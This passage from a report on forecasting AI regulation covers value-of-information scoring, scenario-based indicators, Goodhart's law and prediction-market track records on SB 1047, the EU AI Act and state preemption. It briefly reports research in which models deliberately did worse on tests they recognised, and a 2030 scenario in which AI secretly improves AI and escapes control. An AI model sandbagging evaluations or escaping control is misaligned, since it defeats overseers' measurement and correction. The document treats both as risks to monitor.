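- 2.4 if developers had to shut down an expensive AI system because it was seeking power.

Multiplying these four numbers together gives about 1,400, which would raise the group's average starting risk from 0.25% to an impossible 350%. When seven of the superforecasters considered all four events happening together, they multiplied the risk by only 10.7. Dependence between the events is only part of the explanation. One forecaster, who would raise his or her estimate a hundredfold after the first event, pulled up the average for that event, and the group's average starting risk had risen to 0.94% by the second survey. Still, multiplying the four numbers would have greatly overstated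 the combined effect.

Asking about combinations is hard work for forecasters, who each had to give two probabilities for each of the 16 combinations of the four events. With ten questions about AI regulation, it would be more realistic to ask only about combinations of the three or four that seem most closely connected.

### Which questions are worth asking?

The same study has a way to measure how much a question is worth, called value of information. It combines how far each answer would move someone's belief with how likely that answer is. If p is the belief before an answer and q the belief after it, the size of the move is

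KL(q, p) = q × log(q/p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

which statisticians call the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The value of the question is the average move:

value = P(Yes) × KL(after Yes, before) + P(No) × KL(after No, before)

McCaslin and colleagues then divide this by the value of learning the final truth. The result is the share of a person's uncertainty that she can expect the question to remove.

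A forecaster gave the fine of at least €10 million a 40% chance under success and 20% under failure. Using logarithms to base 2, a Yes raises her probability of success from 50% to 67%, which is worth 0.082, and a No lowers it to 43%, which is worth 0.015. She expects a Yes 30% of the time, so the average is 0.3 × 0.082 + 0.7 × 0.015, or 0.035. At even odds, learning the truth is worth 1, so the question should remove about 3.5% of her uncertainty. The next table gives the results for some other questions about AI rules, using the invented probabilities given with them and even starting odds.

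| Question | Chance of Yes under success | Chance of Yes under failure | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the EU delay its high-risk duties a second time? | 20% | 60% | 12.5% |
| Will developers disclose most intrusions within 30 days? | 60% | 25% | 9.3% |
| Will the EU's public list include most of the leading companies' flagships? | 90% | 60% | 9.1% |
| Will the Commission designate a model on grounds other than compute? | 25% | 5% | 6.1% |
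| Will the Commission fine a provider at least €10 million? | 40% | 20% | 3.5% |

A designation would be stronger evidence than any other Yes in the table, with a likelihood ratio of 5, but the question ranks fourth because the answer will probably be No. The question about the list ranks higher, even though a Yes has a ratio of only 1.5, because a No would be strong evidence of failure and has a one-in-four chance.

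Popular questions can do very badly on this measure. To find better ones, McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. They asked for events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would change the person's estimate of extinction risk, and offered $1,000 for questions that ranked among the most valuable. The team turned the answers into 75 questions, and eight superforecasters rated them.

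Among questions that would resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Knowing the outcome of a well-known bet on whether a machine will pass the Turing test by 2029 would remove 0.27% of the superforecasters' uncertainty about extinction, and knowing the answer to a popular question about compute restrictions would remove 0.13%. Knowing whether AI will shut people out of voting or banking would remove 3.6%, and that question was the most informative of the 2030 questions for both the superforecasters and a separate group of experts.

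The ranking is fragile because only four to six experts rated each question, and the superforecasters' 3.6% came mostly from one person. The answers show what would change these people's minds, but nobody yet knows whether they would be right to change them. The method should transfer to AI regulation fairly easily, and it would probably be cheaper with shorter interviews that each produced one or two questions. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) has opened four of the indicators to public forecasts, which should at least help with the small sample.

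Even a good forecasting question rarely settles a disagreement. In an earlier project, the Forecasting Research Institute spent eight weeks with 22 people who disagreed about AI risk. By the end, one side's median estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the other's was 0.12%. The institute expected one of the best questions from the project to close only about 5% of that gap when it resolves in 2030.

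Some events can also be evidence of both success and failure. The experts in the 2024 study thought extinction about twice as likely if AI systems shut people out of public life. But in a reply to a reader, the Forecasting Research Institute notes that the worried side in the earlier project would have become less worried after a series of AI disasters that killed many people, mostly because they expected governments to react. A serious accident in 2027 could be evidence that the present rules are failing and that better ones are coming, so the two are worth asking about separately.

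### Turning scenarios into questions

In *Future Indices*, Page, Aiken and Murdick (2020) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) described three scenarios for 2025, which differed in whether US-China tensions rose and whether the AI industry boomed. They broke each scenario into trends that would come before it, such as rising tensions, and then chose statistics for each trend, such as the value of trade between the two countries.

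A crowd of forecasters predicted each statistic, and the researchers compared the prediction with a line drawn from past data:

trend departure = (crowd's forecast − projection from past data) ÷ width of the projection's 95% interval

For trade in 2021, the crowd expected $505 billion, $142 billion below the projection. Dividing that gap by the interval's width, $156 billion, gives a departure of about 0.9 toward higher tension. The other three statistics for tension had departures of 1.1, 0.5 and 0, so the average of all four was 0.6. Page and colleagues added up such results and concluded that the two scenarios with rising tension were the most likely.

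On the first 16 statistics, the crowd's average error was 0.34, compared with 0.55 for projections from historical data, according to CSET's *crowd outperforms projections from historical data in early results*. The crowd clearly beat the projections on eight statistics and lost on three. But it wrongly expected the Defense Department's spending on AI to rise above the trend. Higher defence spending was one of the signs that had favoured the two leading scenarios, so a mistake about one trend can change which scenarios seem most likely.

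Someone could use this method to track the five patterns of AI regulation, but it needs past data, and there is no ten-year record of model evaluations under the AI Act. It would work better for statistics that existed before the laws, such as market concentration, lobbying or the delay between American and European launches.

Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute also began with scenarios when they brought about 20 forecasters and experts together for two days in spring 2023. They wrote four versions of 2030, which differed in how fast AI advanced, how many actors led it, and whether companies and countries cooperated:

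- In "The Pause Perdures", society limits AI to roughly the next generation after GPT-4 and enforces the limit through laws and norms.
- In "Gatekeeper", an international non-governmental organisation controls the only superintelligent system, under a global agreement that prevents rivals.
- In "Accelerando, Diminuendo", competing companies' systems bring great benefits until about 2028, when life starts to get worse and few people understand why.
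- In "Crash on Takeoff", a company secretly uses AI to improve AI, loses control, and humanity is extinct by 2030.

The experts listed and ranked developments that would push the world towards each scenario. The organisers matched the top twenty or so with policies that could affect them, and small teams then forecast the policies and their effects. These are some of the median forecasts.

| Outcome | Probability |
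|---|---|
| Limits on computing capacity by 2027 | 15% |
| Compulsory reporting of large training runs by 2026 | 15% |
| A US-China treaty on openness about large training runs by 2030 | 16% |
| A joint promise by three of the largest AI labs to constrain development or deployment before 2027 | 50% |
| A "moderate" AI catastrophe by 2030 | 80% |
| An AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of humanity by 2030 | 2% |

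Only five or six people answered a typical question. The 80% is less alarming than it looks because a disaster counted as moderate if it led at least one senior official from a permanent member of the UN Security Council to publicly express concern. Participants thought such a disaster would raise the chance of American compute limits by 2025 from 10% to 30%.

The forecasters expected the most from rules to stop AI agents from calling on language models to improve themselves. They gave such self-improvement a 67% chance with the rules and 90% without them, but gave the rules only a 7% chance of passing by 2027, so learning whether the rules had passed would remove about 3% of the uncertainty about self-improvement. Whether a policy passes can therefore be a poor indicator even when the policy is well worth campaigning for.

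"Accelerando, Diminuendo" describes a scenario in which most of the measures in the table of patterns would look good a year before things went wrong. In 2027, productivity is high, new technologies arrive quickly and people have little reason to complain. It might have helped to measure how many decisions companies had handed over to systems that nobody understood.

### Deciding in advance what to do

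Indicators are more useful if someone has agreed to act on them. The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) recommends concrete triggers for rethinking plans, such as AI systems that can complete several-week software projects on their own, or AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Language models drafted most of the report, and researchers revised it.

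Mehta goes further and ties indicators to safeguards for the models that developers use internally. Besides the measure based on computing power, autonomy and reach, Mehta proposes a score for how consistently a model behaves safely under pressure, and a count of the hours experts have spent attacking the model to find its weaknesses. Hours count for less when the tester has less independence or access. For example, 100 hours by an independent tester with full access to the model's internals would count as 100, but the same time spent through the ordinary public connection would count as 20.

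A powerful model that had little testing or behaved erratically would automatically face tighter controls, such as isolation from networks, a slower rollout or a compulsory audit. Requirements would also tighten for everyone when a "Capability Surge Index" showed the whole industry advancing unusually fast. A government coordinator would have to respond publicly to the index but could decide how much to tighten. Reports of dangerous findings would go to expert groups with prepared responses, so nobody would have to work out who was in charge during an emergency.

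Most forecasts trigger no action when they come true, and Mehta's proposal would fix that. But its weights are placeholders, and Mehta acknowledges that neither of the two American agencies it relies on can make companies report AI incidents or punish them for not reporting. The proposal would therefore have to start as a voluntary pilot. A developer that joined would have a strong reason to improve its scores, whether or not its models became safer.

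### When an indicator carries a reward

People aim for whatever they are rewarded for, a problem economists call Goodhart's law. If politicians judge a regulator by how many fines it issues, it can fine 50 small companies for late forms and avoid the difficult case against a frontier developer. Page and colleagues warn that forecasters could also skew their answers to promote a policy they like.

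Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and cut pollution only while the test was running. An AI developer could report a misleading score even in good faith, because Mehta cites research in which models deliberately did worse on tests they recognised.

Using several measures makes them harder to game. A regulator can easily issue more fines, but it is much harder to also shorten the time to disclosure and reduce severe harm without doing real work. Sarma and colleagues similarly prefer several imperfect signals to one definitive number. This protection is weaker if all the measures come from the same company's records. A long list of measures also lets people pick the results they like after the fact.

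Random audits help because a company can't predict which records will be checked and prepare only those. If a developer files 200 safety records, ten of which are false, an auditor who checks 20 at random has a 66% chance of catching at least one false record. If only one record is false, the chance falls to 10%. Random audits are therefore better at detecting widespread cheating than at finding a single false record, even an important one. Auditors should always check the records on the most dangerous capabilities and choose randomly from the rest.

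Fixing the criteria in advance stops people from changing them once they know the result. But companies then know exactly what to aim at, and a measure that seemed sensible in 2026 may be useless by 2029. Sarma and colleagues note that leading AI benchmarks often stop being informative within two years, as models reach the top scores or train on the answers. They recommend tests that developers can't see beforehand and new questions every month. A regulator could similarly publish its scoring rules but keep the test secret. It should also set a date for reviewing the measures, so that nobody can drop one just because the latest result was embarrassing.

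### Three verdicts from one set of questions

People who disagree about what regulation is for can still use the same questions and weight them differently. For example, Page and colleagues' measure of US-China tension rose from 0.6 to 0.8 when they gave trade half the weight and a minor military statistic only a tenth, although every forecast stayed the same.

The three views of success could work this way too. In this invented example, each result is scored from −1 (much worse than before the law) to +1 (much better), and the percentages show each result's weight under each view.

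| Measure | Result | Risk-prevention view | Innovation view | Accountability view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testing of frontier models | +0.8 | 60% | 10% | 20% |
| Prompt disclosure of incidents | +0.2 | 30% | 10% | 60% |
| New models reaching the EU on time | −0.6 | 5% | 40% | 5% |
| Number of independent suppliers | −0.4 | 5% | 40% | 15% |
| Weighted total | | +0.49 | −0.30 | +0.19 |

All three groups accept the same four facts, but only two call the law a success. If new models reached the EU as quickly as they did before the law, the innovation total would rise to −0.06, so innovation advocates might drop most of their opposition in exchange for faster approvals.

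Weights can't settle every disagreement. Some people with the risk-prevention view would welcome fewer suppliers, so for them that result should count as a plus. Averages also let a good score make up for a terrible one, and nobody who worries about severe harm would accept that excellent paperwork makes up for a thousand deaths. Before the results are known, each group should therefore name any outcome that would make it call the law a failure whatever the total. It should also publish its weights by then, because afterwards everyone will be tempted to choose weights that prove them right.

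## What have forecasters predicted about AI governance, and how accurate were they?

Most of the probabilities in the examples so far were invented. Real forecasts about AI governance come mainly from expert surveys and from websites where people compete or bet by predicting what will happen by a set date. The survey forecasts extend further into the future, but only the websites have much of a track record, and it is still short.

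### A serious accident by 2050

In its survey of 19 May to 10 June 2026, which also covered restrictions on model releases, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely it is that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median estimate was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among members of the public. Forecasters most often had in mind cyberattacks or errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems.

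Assuming such an event happens, both experts and superforecasters gave it a 25% chance of happening by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2035. For experts, the overall chance is then about 16% by 2031 (0.62 × 0.25) and 31% by 2035. These figures are rough because medians don't strictly multiply like this.

A 16% chance by 2031 is roughly 3% a year, so a couple of years without the event would be even weaker evidence that a law works than in the case discussed in the chapter on incidents.

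The survey also compared a slow future, in which AI is only a capable assistant in 2030, with a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The forecasts are the median expert's. A catastrophe here means that over a tenth of the world's population dies within five years.

| Outcome | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI-related catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
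| AI-related catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| AI-related catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

The cybercrime forecasts look low. Reported losses rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025, or about 27% a year, and another six years at that rate would bring them to about $87 billion. The median expert expects less than that in 2031 even with rapid AI progress, though experts give a one-in-four chance of $93 billion or more in that case. The trend alone suggests about $27 billion for 2026, so the FBI's next annual figure will be an early test. (It counts only what victims report, so a campaign to encourage reporting would raise it too.)

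If AI progress is rapid, the median expert sees a roughly 25% chance that two of the eight democracies among today's ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040. Experts who expected more democracies to become authoritarian cited AI's use in surveillance, censorship and repression. This forecast matters mostly to people who hold the accountability view.

### When a percentage is a share of people

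The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, surveyed foreign policy experts over almost the same weeks and received 362 responses. Brandt and Segal report in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways* that only 5% of respondents expect domestic institutions, such as regulators and courts, to keep up with AI. This doesn't mean that respondents gave it a 5% chance. If every respondent had thought there was a 40% chance of institutions keeping up, nobody would have expected it, and the result would have been 0%.

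The same article overstates one result when it says that more than 70% consider a serious accident the most likely trigger for change. In the full results from Brandt and Segal, more than 70% said that an accident or a binding treaty would push countries towards more coherent AI governance, which doesn't mean they thought an accident was the most likely trigger. Still, only 9% thought an accident would make little difference. More than 60% also thought that an accident, or a government takeover of an AI lab, would concentrate frontier AI in fewer hands, so an accident might improve governance but also reduce the number of companies developing frontier AI.

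Among respondents, 46% expect frontier AI to be in a few hands by 2035 and 54% expect it to be in many. Very few took a middle position. Answers differed widely by age, with 61% of those aged 35 to 49 expecting concentration but only 32% of those aged 65 and over, the largest group. If the three main age groups had counted equally, the split would have been about 49 to 51.

CFR recruited respondents from its own membership and partner institutes. Of those who responded, 84% were based in North America, and only 39% called themselves familiar with the technical side of AI. The survey is decent evidence of what the American foreign policy establishment believes, but nobody can score the answers as forecasts, because a respondent who "expects" something might think it 55% or 95% likely.

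### Prices on laws and lawsuits

Forecasting sites post narrower questions with closer deadlines. Several asked whether the United States would adopt AI safety rules in 2026, but they differed on what would count. Metaculus' *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* counts a statute or an executive order that puts at least one new safety requirement on a private company. Manifold runs a market with the same title and resolves it the way Metaculus does. Polymarket, where people bet real money, counts only bills, according to ClearMarket's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety bill before 2027?*

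Kalshi, an American exchange, runs a market on whether products that use large language models will be restricted. According to Solflare's *Will AI regulation become law in 2026?*, a restriction counts if it limits how companies train these products, what customers use them for, or whether foreigners can buy them. A ban on AI companions for children might count, but a requirement to publish safety reports might not.

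Two other questions are whether Congress will override state AI laws (Manifold's *Federal AI preemption passes by January 3, 2027?*) and whether a court will block any part of California's SB 53 (Good Judgment Open's *Before 10 October 2026, will a California state or US federal court*, 2025).

| Event | Site | Chance | Date of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| New federal safety requirement in 2026, by statute or executive order | Metaculus | 21% | 26 July 2026 |
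| The same event | Manifold | 26% | 9 May 2026 |
| Federal AI safety bill becomes law before 2027 | Polymarket | 28%, then 9% | 14 May and 3 June 2026 |
| Federal law restricts products that use language models by 1 January 2027 | Kalshi | 32% | 15 March 2026 |
| Congress overrides state AI laws by 3 January 2027 | Manifold | 38%, then 24% | 24 November 2025 and 24 March 2026 |
| A court blocks part of SB 53 by 10 October 2026 | Good Judgment Open | 72% | 13 February 2026 |

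Manifold put the chance of a statute or an executive order at 26%. Five days later, Polymarket's *US enacts AI safety bill before 2027* put the chance of a new statute alone at 28%. The narrower outcome can't be more likely than the broader one, so unless the definitions differ a lot, at least one of the estimates was wrong. Three weeks later, Polymarket's estimate had fallen by two thirds.

Prices jump like this partly because so few people trade; only 13 had traded in the preemption market. Another Polymarket question, reported in Orrery's *Trump orders federal review of AI model releases by July 31?*, rose nine points in a day to 59% at the end of June 2026, with so little trading ($524) that one person acting on a hunch could have caused the rise.

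The preemption market's result would also be very weak evidence of whether the outcome was good. The market resolves as Yes even if Congress overrides only some state laws, or replaces them with stricter federal rules. Its deadline is the day the new Congress meets, so the Democrats' midterm victory affects the result only by changing what the outgoing members do in their last weeks.

### The veto of SB 1047

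SB 1047, the stricter California bill that came before SB 53, has the best-documented forecasts of any AI legislation. The legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom had until the end of September to sign or veto it.

*Why do people think there's a ~50% chance that Newsom will veto*, an online discussion from before the decision on SB 1047, compares that forecast with Newsom's record of vetoing about 15% of the bills that reached him. Some commenters explained the gap by saying that this bill was unusual. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, had publicly opposed it, which one commenter believed she had never done before with a California Democrat's state bill, and Newsom seemed to have presidential ambitions. By 20 September, the chance of a veto had risen to 75% on Manifold's *Which action will Governor Newsom take regarding SB 1047?*. Newsom vetoed the bill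 nine days later.

Forecasting the base rate would have scored 0.72 on the Brier scale (lower is better), compared with 0.25 for a forecast of 50% and 0.06 for one of 75%. Forecasters who moved away from the base rate did better here because that rate came mostly from routine bills, which a former Speaker would have had no reason to oppose.

The final forecast in Metaculus' *Will California Senate Bill 1047 … be enacted before October 1, 2024?* (2024) was 1%, which looks superb, but the site's own score is less flattering. For a yes-or-no question, its baseline score is

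100 × (1 + log₂ p)

averaged over the time the question is open, where p is the probability the forecast gave to what actually happened. Always saying 50% scores 0, and complete confidence in the right answer scores 100. The 118 forecasters together scored 19.9, about what someone would get by giving a 57% chance of failure from start to finish. They were only slightly better than a coin toss for much of those eight weeks, and the 1% came when there was almost nothing left to predict.

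On Polymarket, a larger market had 519 traders who exchanged $554,000, according to Struct's *Will California pass SB 1047 AI safety bill?* (2024). But SB 1047 alone was a poor guide to California's AI policy. MultiState's *California's Newsom Signs 18 AI Bills But Vetoes SB 1047* (2024) reports that Newsom signed 18 other AI bills that September.

### Other settled questions

Closing forecasts overstate forecasters' accuracy on other questions too. *When will the EU pass the AI Act?* (Schoenegger, 2021) opened on Metaculus more than two years before the answer was known. The last estimate was 30 May 2024, nine days after the EU's governments gave their final approval on 21 May. The European Parliament had already voted for the Act in March, so an estimate from 2022 would have been a better test of the forecasters' accuracy.

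The same goes for the 99% in Beck, Aldred and Morrison (2023), in *Will the EU AI Act implement regulations on foundation models?*, since the hard time to answer was November 2023, when France, Germany and Italy were resisting binding rules for such models. It goes for the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates* too, which closed at 1% shortly before 2026 began with no such law. (Congress did pass the TAKE IT DOWN Act in 2025, which bans intimate images that people publish without the subject's consent, including AI-generated ones. RAND had said in its question that this regulates content, not AI systems.)

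Forecasts made well before the outcome is known are more useful. In October 2024, Metaculus' *Will the US or California require licenses to train large AI models* (2023) gave a 10% chance of licences before 2026, and neither government introduced them. Good Judgment Open's *Will the State of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE)* (2025) rose from 31% to 59% in a day soon after it opened in late November 2025. New York's governor signed the act in December.

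The only question here with a clear answer from 2026 is about the EU. On 9 May, traders on Manifold's *Will the EU AI Act lead to an enforcement action* put the chance that European authorities would publicly announce a formal action against a frontier developer that year at 63%. Under the market's rules, a formal request for information counts as an action, and in October the Commission named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients of such requests. The answer should therefore be Yes, although nobody has paid a fine and a determined trader could still argue that letters headed "Simple request for information" are not formal requests.

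| Event | Forecast | When | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 becomes law | 26% | September 2024 | No | 0.07 |
| US or California requires licences before 2026 | 10% | October 2024 | No | 0.01 |
| RAISE Act becomes law | 59% | November 2025 | Yes | 0.17 |
| EU takes formal action against a frontier developer in 2026 | 63% | May 2026 | Yes, under the written rules | 0.14 |

The average Brier score is about 0.10, much better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. But it takes hundreds of questions to tell good forecasters from slightly worse ones, and this average covers only four, from three sites. If no court blocked any part of SB 53 by 10 October, the 72% forecast of a block would score 0.52, and that single miss would raise the average to 0.18.

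That forecast was probably too high when people made it, because someone had to sue and a judge had to act within eight months. CNA's *xAI loses bid to halt California AI data disclosure law* reports that three weeks later a federal judge refused to suspend a different California law, on training data, because xAI hadn't shown that it was likely to win. California officials were still applying SB 53 in August. At the 2023 workshop run by Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, forecasters gave compulsory reporting of large training runs by 2026 a 15% chance, and Executive Order 14110 seems to have proved them wrong within months.

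### The moratorium that changed shape

The 2025 attempt to stop states from enforcing AI laws is a weaker test of forecasters than it should have been, because most of the surviving forecasts were made after the Senate voted to remove the measure. Metaculus' *Will the One Big Beautiful Bill Act contain a 5+ year AI* (2025) opened only the day before the vote, and its 0.1% forecast dates from after it. The 3% forecast in Good Judgment Open's *Before 1 January 2026, will the US Senate pass "reconciliation" legislation* (2025) was also made after the vote.

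The episode is more useful for showing why resolution criteria must specify which versions of a policy count. The House had passed a flat ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate version made the ban a condition for federal broadband money. A later compromise would have cut it to five years and exempted some state laws, but the deal collapsed, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium For Now*.

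For Manifold's *10 year moratorium on any regulation on AI through Budget reconciliation bill?* (2025), the creator had to decide what counted as a ban while people were trading. A penalty so harsh that no state would dare to regulate would count, but one that merely discouraged regulation wouldn't. When asked for numbers, the creator said that $500 million per state was too little and $40 billion might be enough. After the 99 to 1 vote, the creator reversed the market's resolution and closed the market to work out the details. Good Judgment Open avoided these problems by specifying in two short sentences of its original question that a moratorium of any length counted, as did one tied to federal funding.

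The State of AI Report, an annual review of the industry, predicted that Trump would issue an unconstitutional executive order to ban state AI laws. He issued an order in December 2025, but courts decide whether it is unconstitutional, and State of AI Report's *Federal vs state AI regulation* described the first lawsuits as still to come. Manifold's market on the prediction, *Trump issues an unconstitutional executive order to ban state AI legislation*, stood at 82% in April 2026. It will resolve according to the grade that the report gives its own prediction, so the 82% is mostly a forecast of how generous that grade will be. If the report gives no grade, the market's creator will ask Anthropic's best model.

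### What the record leaves out

All of the questions on these sites are about whether a government or a court will do something, and none are about whether anything got safer, cheaper or fairer as a result. Votes are easier to check, since they have a date and an official record, while a law's effects take years to appear and have to be compared with an estimate of what would have happened without it. So a forecaster who is very good at predicting votes may not know which laws work.

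The surveys do ask about harm, but feedback on those forecasts is very slow. The question about a serious accident by 2050 can resolve early as Yes, but it can't resolve as No until 2051. Any score calculated in the next 24 years would therefore be biased towards pessimists, because an accident would count against forecasters who gave low probabilities, while years without one would not yet count in their favour.

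Forecasts about AI progress can be checked sooner, and experts have done badly on them. In a survey from November and December 2025, the median expert predicted that the best AI system would solve 14% of the hard problems on a programming benchmark in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A reader pointed out that 33% meant 5 of 15 problems, and that earlier models had already solved three between them. Experts and superforecasters had also underestimated progress on three older benchmarks.

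This matters for the forecasts of harm because they depend heavily on the speed of AI progress. The median expert gave a 1% chance of a catastrophe by 2050 if progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. If those were the only two possibilities, someone who gives rapid progress a 20% chance should put the overall risk at 1.8%. If the right probability for rapid progress is 60%, the overall risk is 3.4%, nearly twice as high, without any change in her views about regulation. Forecasts about laws aren't necessarily too low as well, because faster progress could either frighten governments into acting or leave them too far behind to try.

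### Does anyone use these forecasts?

In an online debate about whether charities should keep funding forecasting research, critics doubted that it changes decisions. One argued that somebody has to show that a forecast led to a different and better decision, not just say that it informed a policy.

FRI's chief executive agrees with that standard but says most of the institute's influence is confidential. He says its work has informed the safety policies of frontier AI companies, research at American and British government agencies, and senior American national security officials. FRI has described these cases to its funders and asked them to judge how valuable the work was. In its clearest public example, which is more modest, an earlier forecasting tournament suggested that most existing AI benchmarks would soon be too easy, and that progress on them wouldn't settle disagreements about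 AI's effects. This helped prompt Coefficient Giving, a charitable funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, to pay for better benchmarks.

The confidential cases may well be real, but outsiders can't give them much weight, and a grant programme is very different from a law. The reply is stronger on trust. Governments will spend billions of dollars on the advice of economists and AI experts who flatly disagree, so it is worth spending a small fraction of that money to record what each group expects and see who is right. The forecasts that underestimated AI progress are useful in this way, even though they were wrong. FRI also admits that it hasn't yet fitted its conditional forecasts to what decision-makers need, and isn't sure the research will be influential enough.

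A funder or regulator could test whether forecasts change its decisions. Before reading any forecasts, officials would write down what they planned to do about, say, 60 applications or inspections. They would then receive forecasts for a random 30. If their final decisions departed from the plan no more often in those 30 than in the rest, the forecasts weren't changing their decisions. If they departed more often, the officials could check a year later whether the changes were for the better.
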